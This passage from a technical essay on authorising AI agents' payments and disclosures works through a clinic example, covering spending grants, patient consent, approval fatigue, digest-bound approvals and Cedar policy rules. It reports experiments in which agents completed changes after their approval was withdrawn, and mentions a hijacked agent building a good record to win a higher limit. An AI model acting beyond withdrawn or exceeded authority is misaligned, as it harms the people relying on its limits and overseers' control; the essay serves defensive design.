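| 3. £6,000 to a listed supplier at a new bank account | £14,000 | No | The account is not on the list |
| 4. £9,500 to a listed supplier | £14,000 | Yes | The total rises to £23,500 |
| 5. £7,000 to a listed supplier | £23,500 | No | The total would be £30,500 |

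Payment 5 fails only because of the agent's earlier payments. If it had arrived before payment 4, the grant would have covered it and excluded payment 4 instead. Someone entitled to act for the clinic can permit the payment for the treatment couch without raising the limit for later payments. Payments 1 and 4 still need the finance lead's approval, because the grant is only one of the conditions for admitting them.

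The engine also has to check fields that are not in the grant. Suppose the agent emails the assessment to Harbour Mobility and adds a second address in blind copy. The message would pass a check of the "to" field alone, but an engine that treats any unexpected field as out of scope would stop it.

In the Internet-Draft *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, which expires on 13 February 2027, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) list gaps in OAuth's support for authorising agents but do not propose a protocol. They suggest that a user could approve a budget and other limits in advance, and that the authorisation server could then check each detailed request against those limits.

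An example from Chen and colleagues shows why the running total has to be shared. A traveller sets a budget of 100 units for a whole trip. A flight agent and a hotel agent each have valid permission to spend from it, so together they can overspend. If the clinic adds a second paying agent, both agents must draw on the same £30,000, and the engine should reserve each amount as soon as it allows a payment. Chen and colleagues also want a lasting record of who issued a grant, its exact scope, when it began and which version of the policy applied.

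### The owner's grant is not evidence of the patient's agreement

The clinic's other standing grant covers sending the mobility assessment to Harbour Mobility. The clinic issued it in January, before the patient's first visit in March, so the grant cannot show whether she agreed to this, refused or never heard of it.

Suppose 80% of the clinic's patients would agree to such a disclosure. Let *q* be the chance that the clinic would issue the grant, which does not depend on this patient's view. The chance that she agrees, given that the grant exists, is:

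0.8*q* / (0.8*q* + 0.2*q*) = 0.8

The owner's grant does not change the estimated 80% chance that the patient would consent. A broader grant, covering every record and every supplier, would permit more disclosures without changing that estimate. Even a near-certain forecast would not be consent, because the patient may decide differently from everyone else.

Chen and colleagues partly recognise this. They define a data subject as someone whom the data describes but who is neither the resource owner nor a party to the authorisation. If an agent accesses such a person's data, they would require the evidence to show that it did and the records to name whose authority permits the access. The clinic could comply by naming itself. An auditor would then see that nobody had asked the patient, but the draft would not require the clinic to ask her.

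### When relying on the owner makes sense

A clinic could reasonably reply that its permission should be enough. It has a name, an insurer and a regulator, so the patient knows whom to hold responsible. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose credentials that would strengthen the link between an agent and whoever is responsible for it. An outside service could use them to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

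The patient may also have answered the question already, on a form she signed at her first appointment. An engine that ignores the form disregards her decision and makes her answer twice. Relying on the form also lets the clinic act at once, which matters if a patient leaves hospital on Friday afternoon, needs a chair by Monday and does not answer her phone.

Only the argument about earlier consent concerns what the patient wants. Accountability helps her after the supplier's staff have already read the file. The need for speed is real, but the clinic can meet it by asking her for standing consent at the assessment appointment, before anything is urgent.

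If the patient's earlier consent is in the clinic's own register, the engine can look it up and does not need to rely on the clinic's general assurance. Reliance matters when another organisation holds the record, for example a hospital that asked her before referring her. The clinic could soundly rely on a signed statement from the hospital that gives:

- the patient's identity and the name of the person who asked her
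- the data, recipient and purpose she agreed to
- the date of her answer and when it expires
- a way for the clinic to learn that she has changed her mind

The clinic should also check the hospital's statements against the original forms from time to time. If an auditor picks 60 disclosures at random and finds a valid consent for every one, the clinic can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all disclosures lack one, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean results. Such an audit shows that the hospital is generally reliable, but the engine still needs the statement about this patient.

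### What repeated prompts cost

Asking for permission every time soon takes a lot of time. If the agent proposes 200 effects a day and each prompt takes 20 seconds to answer, someone at the clinic spends about 67 minutes a day answering them. If the policy asks about only 5% of the effects, the ten prompts take under four minutes, but the other 190 effects go ahead without anyone looking at them.

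Recent evidence suggests that many people do not read permission prompts. If they did, prompting for every action would be worth an hour a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they may read one substantial request more carefully than many small ones.

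To test attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. They caught 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, which it sells as part of the product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

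Reviewers' habits can shift over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Among 400 reviewers, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenths of reviews.

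Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the rise. Better code might explain at least part of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they accept that some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, and it cannot show whether knowing about incidents changed anyone's behaviour.

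Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation for the clinic. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of bad effects during the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. Over 200 prompts, she catches:

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

With only ten prompts a day, her rate stays at 17%, but she can catch only the bad effects that the policy sends her. She therefore catches more when asked less often if the policy sends her at least 47% of all bad effects. Neither rate is good, which is another reason to leave exact checks to ordinary code.

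A run of past approvals gives software only weak evidence of what the approver wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the records lead has approved ten disclosures in a row, the engine should not infer permission for the eleventh.

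Rules written in advance are not enough by themselves either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Standing policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model decide.

Prompt fatigue is mainly a problem for the owner. If the clinic sends out 30 assessments a day, the records lead gets 30 requests, but each patient gets only one. A patient who hears from the clinic twice a year is not tired of being asked. Asking her takes the receptionist's time on the phone, which is a reason to seek standing consent where the patient's needs will recur, but not to skip her consent.

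### Choices between "once" and "always"

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, software that offers permissions broader than approval of a single action but narrower than "Always allow". It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside software. On many systems, "Always allow" covers every later use of such a tool, whatever the input. A user who chooses it so that an agent can search one sales folder also lets the agent search her whole home directory.

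ConLeash describes each call by the source of the data, its destination, its sensitivity and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call φ falls within an earlier permission φ′ only if all four parts do:

φ ⊑ φ′ if source ⊑ source′ ∧ destination ⊑ destination′ ∧ sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ ∧ effects ⊑ effects′

The sign ⊑ means "is no broader than". If the call fits, it runs without a prompt. Otherwise, the user sees choices of increasing breadth, such as this file, its folder or the whole project. She can also set prohibitions that later permissions cannot override.

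Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons in a study of 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Each person completed three of six recorded tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

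| Measure | ConLeash | Ordinary buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which people chose a standing permission | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| What that permission covered | A stated scope | Every use of the tool |
| Median confidence in the permission's scope, out of 5 | 5 | 3 |
| People who preferred it | 15 | 0 |

One participant had no preference. ConLeash also let 41.9% of calls through under earlier permissions, without prompting the user again. The study shows that people will choose a limited standing permission when offered one, although it had only 16 participants. It does not establish that participants refused more of the unwanted actions.

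Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real working sessions from six developers. Of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission, ConLeash flagged 278 and "Always allow" flagged none. This comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. ConLeash also relies on a language model to classify each call, so it can fail to ask for permission if the model misreads one. Its rules cannot yet express time limits such as "allow for today", which the clinic's grants need.

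The clinic could offer its records lead similar choices, such as sharing this document once or sharing mobility assessments with Harbour Mobility until August. Her choice would still give only the clinic's permission, because "consent" in Li and colleagues' design means the agreement of the person using the agent. The receptionist could separately ask the patient whether to allow one copy or updates for the same wheelchair. All the study's participants had some experience with AI agents, so the clinic would have to check whether patients understand the options.

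### Agents that change under a grant

A well-scoped grant from the clinic can stay in force after the agent has changed, because agents acquire tools, store new instructions in memory and move to newer models. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by setting two separate limits on each grant.

One is a fixed ceiling, *B*, on the effects that the grant can ever allow. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority, *P*, can shrink freely or grow when it meets stated conditions. Whatever authority someone proposes, the engine keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

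*P* = proposed authority ∩ *B*

The clinic might start its agent at £2,000 per payment and raise this to £5,000 after three months without an error. If someone then proposes £15,000 because of the agent's good record, the engine still limits payments to £10,000, and only a new grant from the clinic can raise that ceiling. Zhang and Zhang insist on a new grant because an agent often produces the evidence of its own good performance. A hijacked agent could pay small invoices correctly until it had earned a higher limit.

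The other limit is a list of the kinds of change that do not suspend the grant. Any other change suspends it before the next action, even if that action is a £40 payment. Relevant changes include a new model, new tools, new sub-agents and untrusted text that has become a lasting instruction. If the agent reads an email about a "new payment procedure" and saves it to memory, the clinic should review the change before the agent pays anyone else. Moving to a new phase of a task can also matter, because sending an email has different consequences from drafting it, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

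Zhang and Zhang place their scheme between granting authority for a whole session and confirming each action. A session-wide grant involves no later check of whether the agent is still the same, while confirming each action repeats that check every time and requires the most prompts. They prove that no change in the agent can produce an effect above the ceiling, assuming that the agent cannot bypass or alter the monitor, that sub-agents never get more authority than the ceiling allows, and that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do.

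The paper contains no measurements, so it is unclear how often harmless updates would suspend a grant. The owner also sets the ceiling, so if the clinic includes every patient's file, the agent could send out all of them without contradicting the proof.

### Effects that need a fresh answer

Some actions should need fresh approval even when a standing grant covers them. Chen and colleagues' draft addresses such actions when they are high-impact or irreversible. The approval should be tied to the action's specific details, and the system should verify it before the action takes effect.

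In the draft's example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday, the assistant asks for permission to book parks and write to her calendar. The request doesn't specify the park or the price, and she may no longer connect it with Monday's conversation. The draft distinguishes her general permission to book parks from evidence that she approved one park, at $25, on a particular date. OAuth has no standard form for that evidence.

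The draft also points out that an agent can click an "Approve" button itself, so it asks for methods an agent cannot fake, such as a fingerprint scan. Jenkins and colleagues similarly suggest that people should have to authenticate themselves for highly sensitive decisions, not just answer yes or no.

The clinic can adopt these requirements now, but it cannot claim to follow a standard, because the draft may change or lapse. It also has to extend them to the patient, because Alice, who gives approval in the draft's example, is the resource owner. Her approval corresponds to the clinic's permission for one effect.

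### When a standing permission must lapse

When the facts behind a standing permission change, the permission should either stop covering some effects or end altogether. The same change can affect the clinic's grant and the patient's consent differently.

| Change | The clinic's standing grant | The patient's standing consent |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | Does not cover the new payee or account, but continues for the others | Does not cover the new recipient until she agrees |
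| New purpose | Does not cover a loan to a supplier if the clinic issued it for paying invoices | Does not cover staff training if she agreed to wheelchair adjustments |
| Changed agent | Stops until the clinic reviews the change, unless it listed that kind of change in advance | Continues if the same people see the same data for the same purpose |
| Elapsed time | Ends on a fixed date or after a set number of payments | Ends on a fixed date or when she no longer needs the service |

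If a larger company buys Harbour Mobility and moves its records to a shared system, more people may be able to read the patient's measurements. The clinic should treat the buyer as a new recipient and ask for her consent again, even if Harbour Mobility keeps its name.

The engine can compare purposes only if the stated purpose comes from a source the agent cannot edit, such as a work order that clinic staff created.

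A new model affects the clinic's grant because it may handle invoices differently. It usually doesn't affect the patient's consent, which covers the disclosure, unless the model's provider can read the assessment. The provider is then a new recipient. A service might also start using its own AI on records that a person has allowed only an outside agent to process. Chen and colleagues say that consent to one of these uses must not imply consent to the other.

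Time limits should match how quickly the facts go out of date. The clinic might review its supplier list once a year, but a patient's measurements may be wrong after six months. Zhang and Zhang count actions instead of days, which protects against an agent making a thousand payments before the expiry date. The clinic can set both limits and end the permission at whichever comes first.

Jenkins and colleagues warn that another agent may keep acting as though consent were still in force. The engine should therefore check the current record before each effect, so that it also catches a withdrawal while a disclosure is pending. It should also warn staff two weeks before a permission expires. If nobody renews the permission, the engine goes back to asking about each effect and should not treat the patient's silence as a renewal.

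## Keeping approval and consent tied to the action carried out

Even if the engine checks the consent register just before the agent sends a document, the patient may withdraw consent between the check and the sending, or she may have consented to a different document. Authentic evidence can fail to authorise the agent's action in three ways.

| What goes wrong | The £8,000 payment | The mobility assessment |
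|---|---|---|
| The evidence covers a different effect | The finance lead approved a payment to the supplier's usual account, but the payment names another account | The patient agreed to the shortened version, but the agent attaches the full one |
| Someone withdrew the evidence, or the facts changed | The finance lead approved at ten, and the supplier cancelled the invoice at eleven | The patient agreed on Monday and withdrew on Thursday morning, but the agent sends the file that afternoon |
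| The agent has already used the evidence | The bank's reply goes missing, so the agent pays again on the same approval | The patient agreed to one copy, and the agent sends a second |

### From approval to effect

The main tool against a mismatch is a digest, a short code that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a different digest, so the gateway can compare two digests to find out whether two actions are identical. For the £8,000 payment, the procedure has five steps:

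1. The agent proposes the payment. The gateway writes it out in a fixed format, including every field, and computes the digest.
2. The gateway stores the payment where the agent cannot change it and shows it to the finance lead.
3. She approves it. Her approval contains the digest, an expiry time and a number that no other approval has.
4. The gateway takes the stored payment, not a new copy from the agent, and checks that its digest matches the approved one.
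5. In one indivisible operation, the payment system confirms that the approval is still in force and unused, marks it as used, and posts the payment. If any part fails, none of it happens.

The digest needs a fixed format because "£8,000" and "8000.00" are the same amount but would give different digests. For the assessment, the digest has to cover the attachment's contents as well as its name, or someone could edit the file after the patient agreed to it.

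Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that follows most of this procedure. They call the match between approval and action "effect binding". If an approval covers digest *d*, and the gateway carries out effect *e* under that approval, then:

digest(*e*) = *d*

The approver's signature must also cover *d*. This approach follows a European payment rule that links the code a payer enters to the amount and payee she sees, so changing either invalidates the code. A disclosure has no amount, and any of its fields may cause harm, so the clinic's digest has to cover every field.

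Agent software often lacks this property. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one passed in part and four failed. Five mechanisms relied on the agent's own saved state to prevent an approval from being used twice, so restoring an earlier state could make a used approval valid again. The clinic should keep its list of used approvals in a database that the agent cannot restore.

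An expiry time limits how out of date an approval can become. A patient can still withdraw consent five minutes after giving it, before the approval expires, so the engine still needs the check in step 5.

### Showing people the real action

The finance lead cannot tell from a digest what payment she is approving, so she has to rely on the description beside it. If the agent writes that description, it may not match the payment. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require trusted software to produce everything on the approval screen from the stored action. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box that marks it as untrusted. Two different actions must also never produce the same screen.

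A test of this used 15 language models as approvers. They refused 30% of the requests that departed from the user's task when given only the acting agent's description, and 98% when given a card produced from the action itself. The cards also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 16%, mostly because the test cards contained placeholder text that looked like a mistake.

No people took part, so the test does not measure how often a finance lead would spot a discrepancy. In a separate simulation, 20% of bad actions got through when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. Those figures depend on assumed rates of human error, but the shorter card did worse because an approver cannot object to a field that is not shown.

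The patient needs the same protection, although she will probably never see a screen. The receptionist should read her the recipient, the document's version and its contents from the gateway's card, not from the agent's summary. The receptionist can then include the digest of that disclosure in her entry in the consent record.

### One complete justification at the moment of effect

Digests and expiry times deal with single pieces of evidence, but a disclosure may need several, from different people. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out a rule for combining them, called commit-time authorisation. When an effect becomes permanent (the "commit"), there must be at least one complete and current justification for that exact effect.

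A justification is a bundle of statements from the people or systems entitled to make them. Santos-Grueiro divides these statements into five kinds.

| Kind of statement | What it has to establish | Example for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, *g* | Permission for this effect is in force | The patient's consent and the records lead's approval |
| Premises, *P* | The facts behind the permission still hold | This is the current version of the assessment |
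| Dependencies, *D* | Any earlier steps are complete | Staff have removed the key-safe code |
| Binding, *b* | The request matches the permitted effect | The file, recipient and purpose give the approved digest |
| Eligibility, *r* | This route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled the job |

For a justification *J* and an effect *e*, the rule is:

valid(*J*, *e*) = complete(*J*) ∧ trusted(*J*) ∧ coherent(*J*) ∧ live(*g*, *e*) ∧ current(*P*) ∧ ready(*D*) ∧ bound(*b*, *e*) ∧ eligible(*r*)

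authorised(*e*) = there is at least one *J* for which valid(*J*, *e*) is true

"Complete" means the bundle contains every statement the policy requires. "Trusted" means each statement came from someone entitled to make it, so the agent cannot supply the patient's consent. "Coherent" means every statement names the same justification. A policy may leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they do not apply, but must always require a grant and a binding.

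One valid justification is enough, even if another has lapsed. Suppose the patient's consent to a single copy expires, but she has also given standing consent that covers the same disclosure. The engine can use the standing consent as long as the rest of that justification is complete.

### When true statements do not add up

Without coherence, the engine can release a file that nobody has properly authorised. Suppose the patient consents to the clinic sending version 7 of her assessment to Harbour Mobility. The therapist then adds a paragraph about two recent falls, creating version 8, which the records lead reads and approves for disclosure. The consent and the approval are both genuine, and neither has been withdrawn, but they apply to different versions.

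The policy requires the patient's consent, the records lead's approval and the current version of the document. An engine that checks for each item separately will find all three.

| Requirement | Justification A, for version 7 | Justification B, for version 8 | Item-by-item check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient consents | Yes | No | Yes, from A |
| The records lead approves | No | Yes | Yes, from B |
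| The version is current | No | Yes | Yes, from B |
| Result | Incomplete | Incomplete | Wrongly passes |

The engine would send version 8, and the supplier would learn about falls that the patient never agreed to disclose. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. In his example, an approval for version 7 of a ticket in a software system is still valid, but someone has revoked a later approval for version 8. A careless check combines the valid permission from the first approval with the current version number from the second.

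In logical terms, the careless check puts two quantifiers in the wrong order:

- careless: for every requirement, there is some justification that meets it
- correct: there is one justification that meets every requirement

To enforce the correct version, the gateway gives each proposed disclosure its own identifier, and everyone who supplies evidence includes that identifier in their statement. The receptionist's entry refers to justification A and the records lead's approval refers to justification B, so the engine will not combine them. It holds the disclosure until the receptionist has rung the patient about version 8.

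If the consent and the approval both contained the digest of the whole disclosure, comparing digests would also reveal the mismatch. The shared identifier is useful for statements that cannot cover the whole disclosure. For example, the contracts office can confirm that Harbour Mobility's contract is in force but has no reason to see the patient's file. By naming the justification, the office links its statement to this disclosure without vouching for the rest.

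A strict version rule can also block harmless work. If the clinic tied consent to the version of the patient's entire record, correcting her postcode would cancel her consent to share her doorway measurements. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks tied to the facts behind each effect allowed all nine harmless cases, while checks that reacted to any change in the service refused all nine. The clinic should therefore track the document it is sending and any outside facts the permission depends on, such as the supplier's contract.

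### Evidence from faults and experiments

These failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories describing faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent carried out, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on changed. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they do not show how common such faults are. None of them involved pooling, and the only evidence for it comes from cases he constructed.

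He also tested whether agents notice when they lose their authority. Five models each did 18 tasks on simulated services. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Partway through a task, the approval or one of those conditions changed. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

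| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The "no signal" column partly reflects the test's design, since the agents could not discover some of the changes. But even when rereading the data would have revealed the change, GPT went ahead without authority in 8 of 14 cases and Sonnet in 9.

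A timely notice stopped nearly all unauthorised completions by the three stronger models. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in runs with a notice happened because it had sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The clinic should tell its agent about a withdrawal, but it cannot rely on the agent receiving the notice in time.

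Checking again shortly before the change is not enough either. In another experiment, one service held approvals and another held the records that agents changed. Software that rechecked both services before making a change caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed every withdrawal that came after the recheck. Santos-Grueiro's design refused the change in both situations. In tests where a single service held everything, an ordinary service was just as safe as his software if it applied the full rule in the same operation as the change. A clinic therefore does not need to buy a particular product.

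Task scores can hide the problem. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Without protection, four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

An agent can continue working after an action is refused. In a set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish to a live site after their approval had lapsed. In 11 of 12 runs, they then followed their instructions for a refusal and published to a test site, for which they had separate permission. Similarly, the clinic could tell its agent that if the engine refuses a disclosure, it should ask staff to contact the patient.

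The software added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission check, compared with a simpler authorisation program applying the same policy. The whole operation took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. For a clinic, the main burden is the staff time needed to set up the rule and to ring the patient again when the document changes.

Santos-Grueiro used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical arguments, to verify that the rule works under stated assumptions:

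- Everyone who supplies evidence is honest, and never reuses an identifier for a different justification.
- Each justification names the version that was current when its grant was given.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- Every protected effect passes through the check.
- The check and the effect form one indivisible operation.

The proof cannot show whether a clinic's own policy is complete, and an honest mistake can break the guarantee. If the receptionist rings about version 7 but enters the identifier for version 8, the engine cannot detect that she described the wrong document.

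### Using an approval only once

An agent can cause harm by using an approval twice, even if the approval is current and matches the action exactly. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an admission rule under which an approval must match the version of the material, rest on current permissions, and not have been used before.

The researchers removed one requirement at a time to find out what each contributes. They ran 20 prescribed situations on three agent platforms with two databases each, for 120 cases per version of the software. Three complete implementations produced no unsafe effects. Removing the single-use requirement led to 12 unsafe effects in 120 cases (10%), all from repeated attempts to use the same approval. That rate reflects how many repeated attempts the researchers put into the test and does not estimate how often they happen in practice.

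Li and colleagues also number each period of permission, so that an approval from an earlier period stays invalid when someone withdraws permission and later gives it again. Suppose the patient consents on Monday, withdraws on Tuesday, and agrees to a new disclosure on Wednesday. Wednesday's consent should not revive the disclosure that was pending on Monday. Removing this safeguard caused six unsafe effects in cases of this kind.

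They also require a new approval when the same content reappears as a new version. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, has a similar requirement for identical content under a new reference. This makes sense for the records lead, who may need to know why someone reissued the document. Ringing the patient again is harder to justify if the words, recipient and purpose are the same. The clinic could reasonably tie her consent to the content and the records lead's approval to the version.

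Single-use permits become difficult when a payment seems to have failed. *Agenra* treats a permit as used even if the tool that received it fails. This is the safe choice because the bank may have paid before its reply was lost. But if the bank did not pay, the supplier is still waiting for £8,000 and the finance lead has to approve the payment again.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, offer a way to recover without paying twice. Their system has three checkpoints before a request leaves. For the clinic's payment, they would work like this:

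1. The system ties its assessment of the £8,000 request to a single transaction, so no other payment can rely on that assessment.
2. It checks the permissions again, uses up the finance lead's confirmation, reserves one use of the clinic's allowance and issues a single pass to the agent.
3. The component that holds the bank credentials claims the pass, after checking once more that the clinic's original permission is active and that the request has not changed.

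A request must pass every checkpoint, because the facts may change between one and the next. At commit, the system sends exactly the request that it tied to the pass. If the permission depends on something that can change, the receiving service must also confirm at that point that it has not changed.

If the bank's reply never arrives, the system keeps the approval reserved for the original payment and checks with the bank whether it was paid. The system may issue a replacement only if the bank confirms that it did not pay and that it will reject the original request if it arrives late. If the bank cannot confirm both, the payment stays unresolved, the system does not retry automatically, and a member of staff has to call the bank.

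Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payments company, and all of them produced the predicted result. In another 40 trials with two providers, cancelling a request and then issuing a replacement caused no duplicates. These results concern services that can look up a past request and block a late one. Ordinary email cannot, so if the clinic's mail server crashes while sending the assessment, staff should check its log before anyone sends another copy.

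Under the strictest setting of *AID-Guard*, which held the agent to an exact list of approved actions, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 35 to 44 percentage points. Often, not every detail is available when an agent starts a task. The clinic can avoid some of this loss by asking for approval after the agent has read the invoice and filled in the payment, when there is an exact action to approve.

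### When approval and consent sit in different systems

The indivisible check in step 5 is simplest when one database holds both the evidence and the effect. But the patient's consent may be in a hospital's register, and the clinic's gateway sends the file. The gateway can query the register to check that she still consents, but she may withdraw consent while the reply is in transit.

Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation. The register checks her consent and issues a single-use permission for this exact disclosure, valid for a few seconds. The gateway uses up the reservation in the same operation that releases the file. If the reservation lasts for time τ and each system's clock is accurate to within ε, the gateway can use it no later than:

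τ + 2ε after the register issued it

If a reservation lasts 10 seconds and the clocks are accurate to within 1 second, the limit is 12 seconds. If the patient withdraws 4 seconds after the register issues the reservation, the gateway could still send her file for another 8 seconds. The register would correctly show that she had withdrawn, and the gateway would have followed its rules.

A shorter reservation reduces this risk but leaves less time to finish the work. In Santos-Grueiro's cloud tests, with 16 programs each changing a different record, about 96% of operations finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and at least 99.69% within a 300-millisecond one. The clinic's systems may be slower, but they should not need minutes. The gateway should request the reservation only after everyone has answered. If the reservation had to last until the finance lead returned from lunch, a withdrawal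 would have no effect during that time.

If reserving consent for even a few seconds is too long, the register must be able to cancel a reservation, or the two systems must complete the change together. Both options require closer cooperation between the hospital and the clinic, and a broken connection could then stop every disclosure. For a wheelchair assessment, a few seconds is probably acceptable, provided staff do not tell patients that a withdrawal takes effect instantly.

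Payments have a similar cut-off. In *AID-Guard*, when the receiving service is separate, a withdrawal stops the payment only if it arrives before the system records the request as submitted. A later withdrawal prevents further payments but does not cancel the one already submitted. The clinic should log the times of the withdrawal and the submission so that it can later establish which came first.

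### After the file has gone

Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover information already disclosed. The clinic can delay disclosure by sending Harbour Mobility a secure link instead of an attachment. The gateway would then check the patient's consent when the supplier opens the link, so she could still stop the disclosure by withdrawing consent after the email had arrived. Once the supplier has opened the file, cancelling the link only prevents further access through it.

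If the patient withdraws consent after that, the clinic can cancel any disclosures still waiting but has to rely on Harbour Mobility to delete the copy it already has. The digest in the log identifies which version went out, so staff can tell the patient what the supplier received and when.

If the agent sent the full assessment by mistake, some of the harm may still be preventable. The patient can change the code on her key safe that afternoon, but the supplier already knows about her son's back, and he can't undo that.

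## Writing the conditions in a policy language

Once the clinic has chosen its conditions, someone has to write them as code, and a mistake in one line can wrongly release a payment or a file. Both of the clinic's rules fit into about 50 lines of Cedar, an open-source authorisation policy language created by Amazon. Cedar's official guide covers version 4.5.

A Cedar request contains a principal, an action, a resource and a context. Here the principal is the agent, and the context is a record of other facts that the gateway sends, such as the amount of a payment and who approved it. A `permit` rule can allow the agent to take the action on the resource, and a `forbid` rule can block it.

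### The clinic's two rules

```
// GRANT: the agent may pay listed suppliers up to £10,000.
@id("pay-grant")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"admin",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Account::"clinic"
)
when {
  context.payee in Group::"listed-suppliers" &&
  context.amount <= 10000
};

// SEPARATION: above £5,000, someone on the finance roster must approve,
// and must not control the account that entered the payment.
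@id("pay-separation")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.amount <= 5000 }
unless {
  context has approver && context has entryControllers &&
  context.approver in Role::"finance-roster" &&
  !context.entryControllers.contains(context.approver)
};

// GRANT: the agent may send mobility assessments to contracted suppliers.
@id("send-grant")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"admin",
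  action == Action::"send",
  resource in RecordClass::"mobility-assessments"
)
when { context.recipient in Group::"contracted-suppliers" };

// APPROVAL: the records lead must approve the disclosure.
@id("send-approval")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
unless {
  context has approver && context.approver in Role::"records-lead"
};

// CONSENT: everyone affected, including the patient, must have agreed.
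@id("send-consent")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
unless {
  resource has patient &&
  context has affected && context has consented &&
  context.affected.contains(resource.patient) &&
  context.consented.containsAll(context.affected)
};
```

In this code, `has` tests whether a fact is present, `contains` whether a list includes one item, and `containsAll` whether it includes every item in another list. `&&` means "and", and `!` means "not". The `entryControllers` list names the controlling parties of the account that entered the payment. The gateway adds a name to `consented` only if the register holds a current consent to this exact disclosure. The code omits the monthly cap, the expiry dates and the check on the supplier's bank account for brevity.

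The two `permit` rules are the clinic's standing grants, and each further condition is a `forbid` rule with exceptions. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, and otherwise denies it. A payment therefore needs a grant and must satisfy every added condition.

### Four requests and their reasons

The decisions below follow from Cedar's published evaluation rules. The clinic loads each rule under the name in its `@id` line, so the engine can report which rules decided the outcome.

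| Request | Facts from the gateway | Decision | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay the £8,000 invoice | The practice manager controls the agent that entered it, and she approved it | Deny | `pay-separation` |
| 2. Pay the same invoice | The practice manager controls the agent, and the finance lead approved | Allow | `pay-grant` |
| 3. Send the assessment | The records lead approved; the patient is affected; the register has no consent | Deny | `send-consent` |
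| 4. Send the shortened assessment | The records lead approved; the patient is affected and has consented | Allow | `send-grant` |

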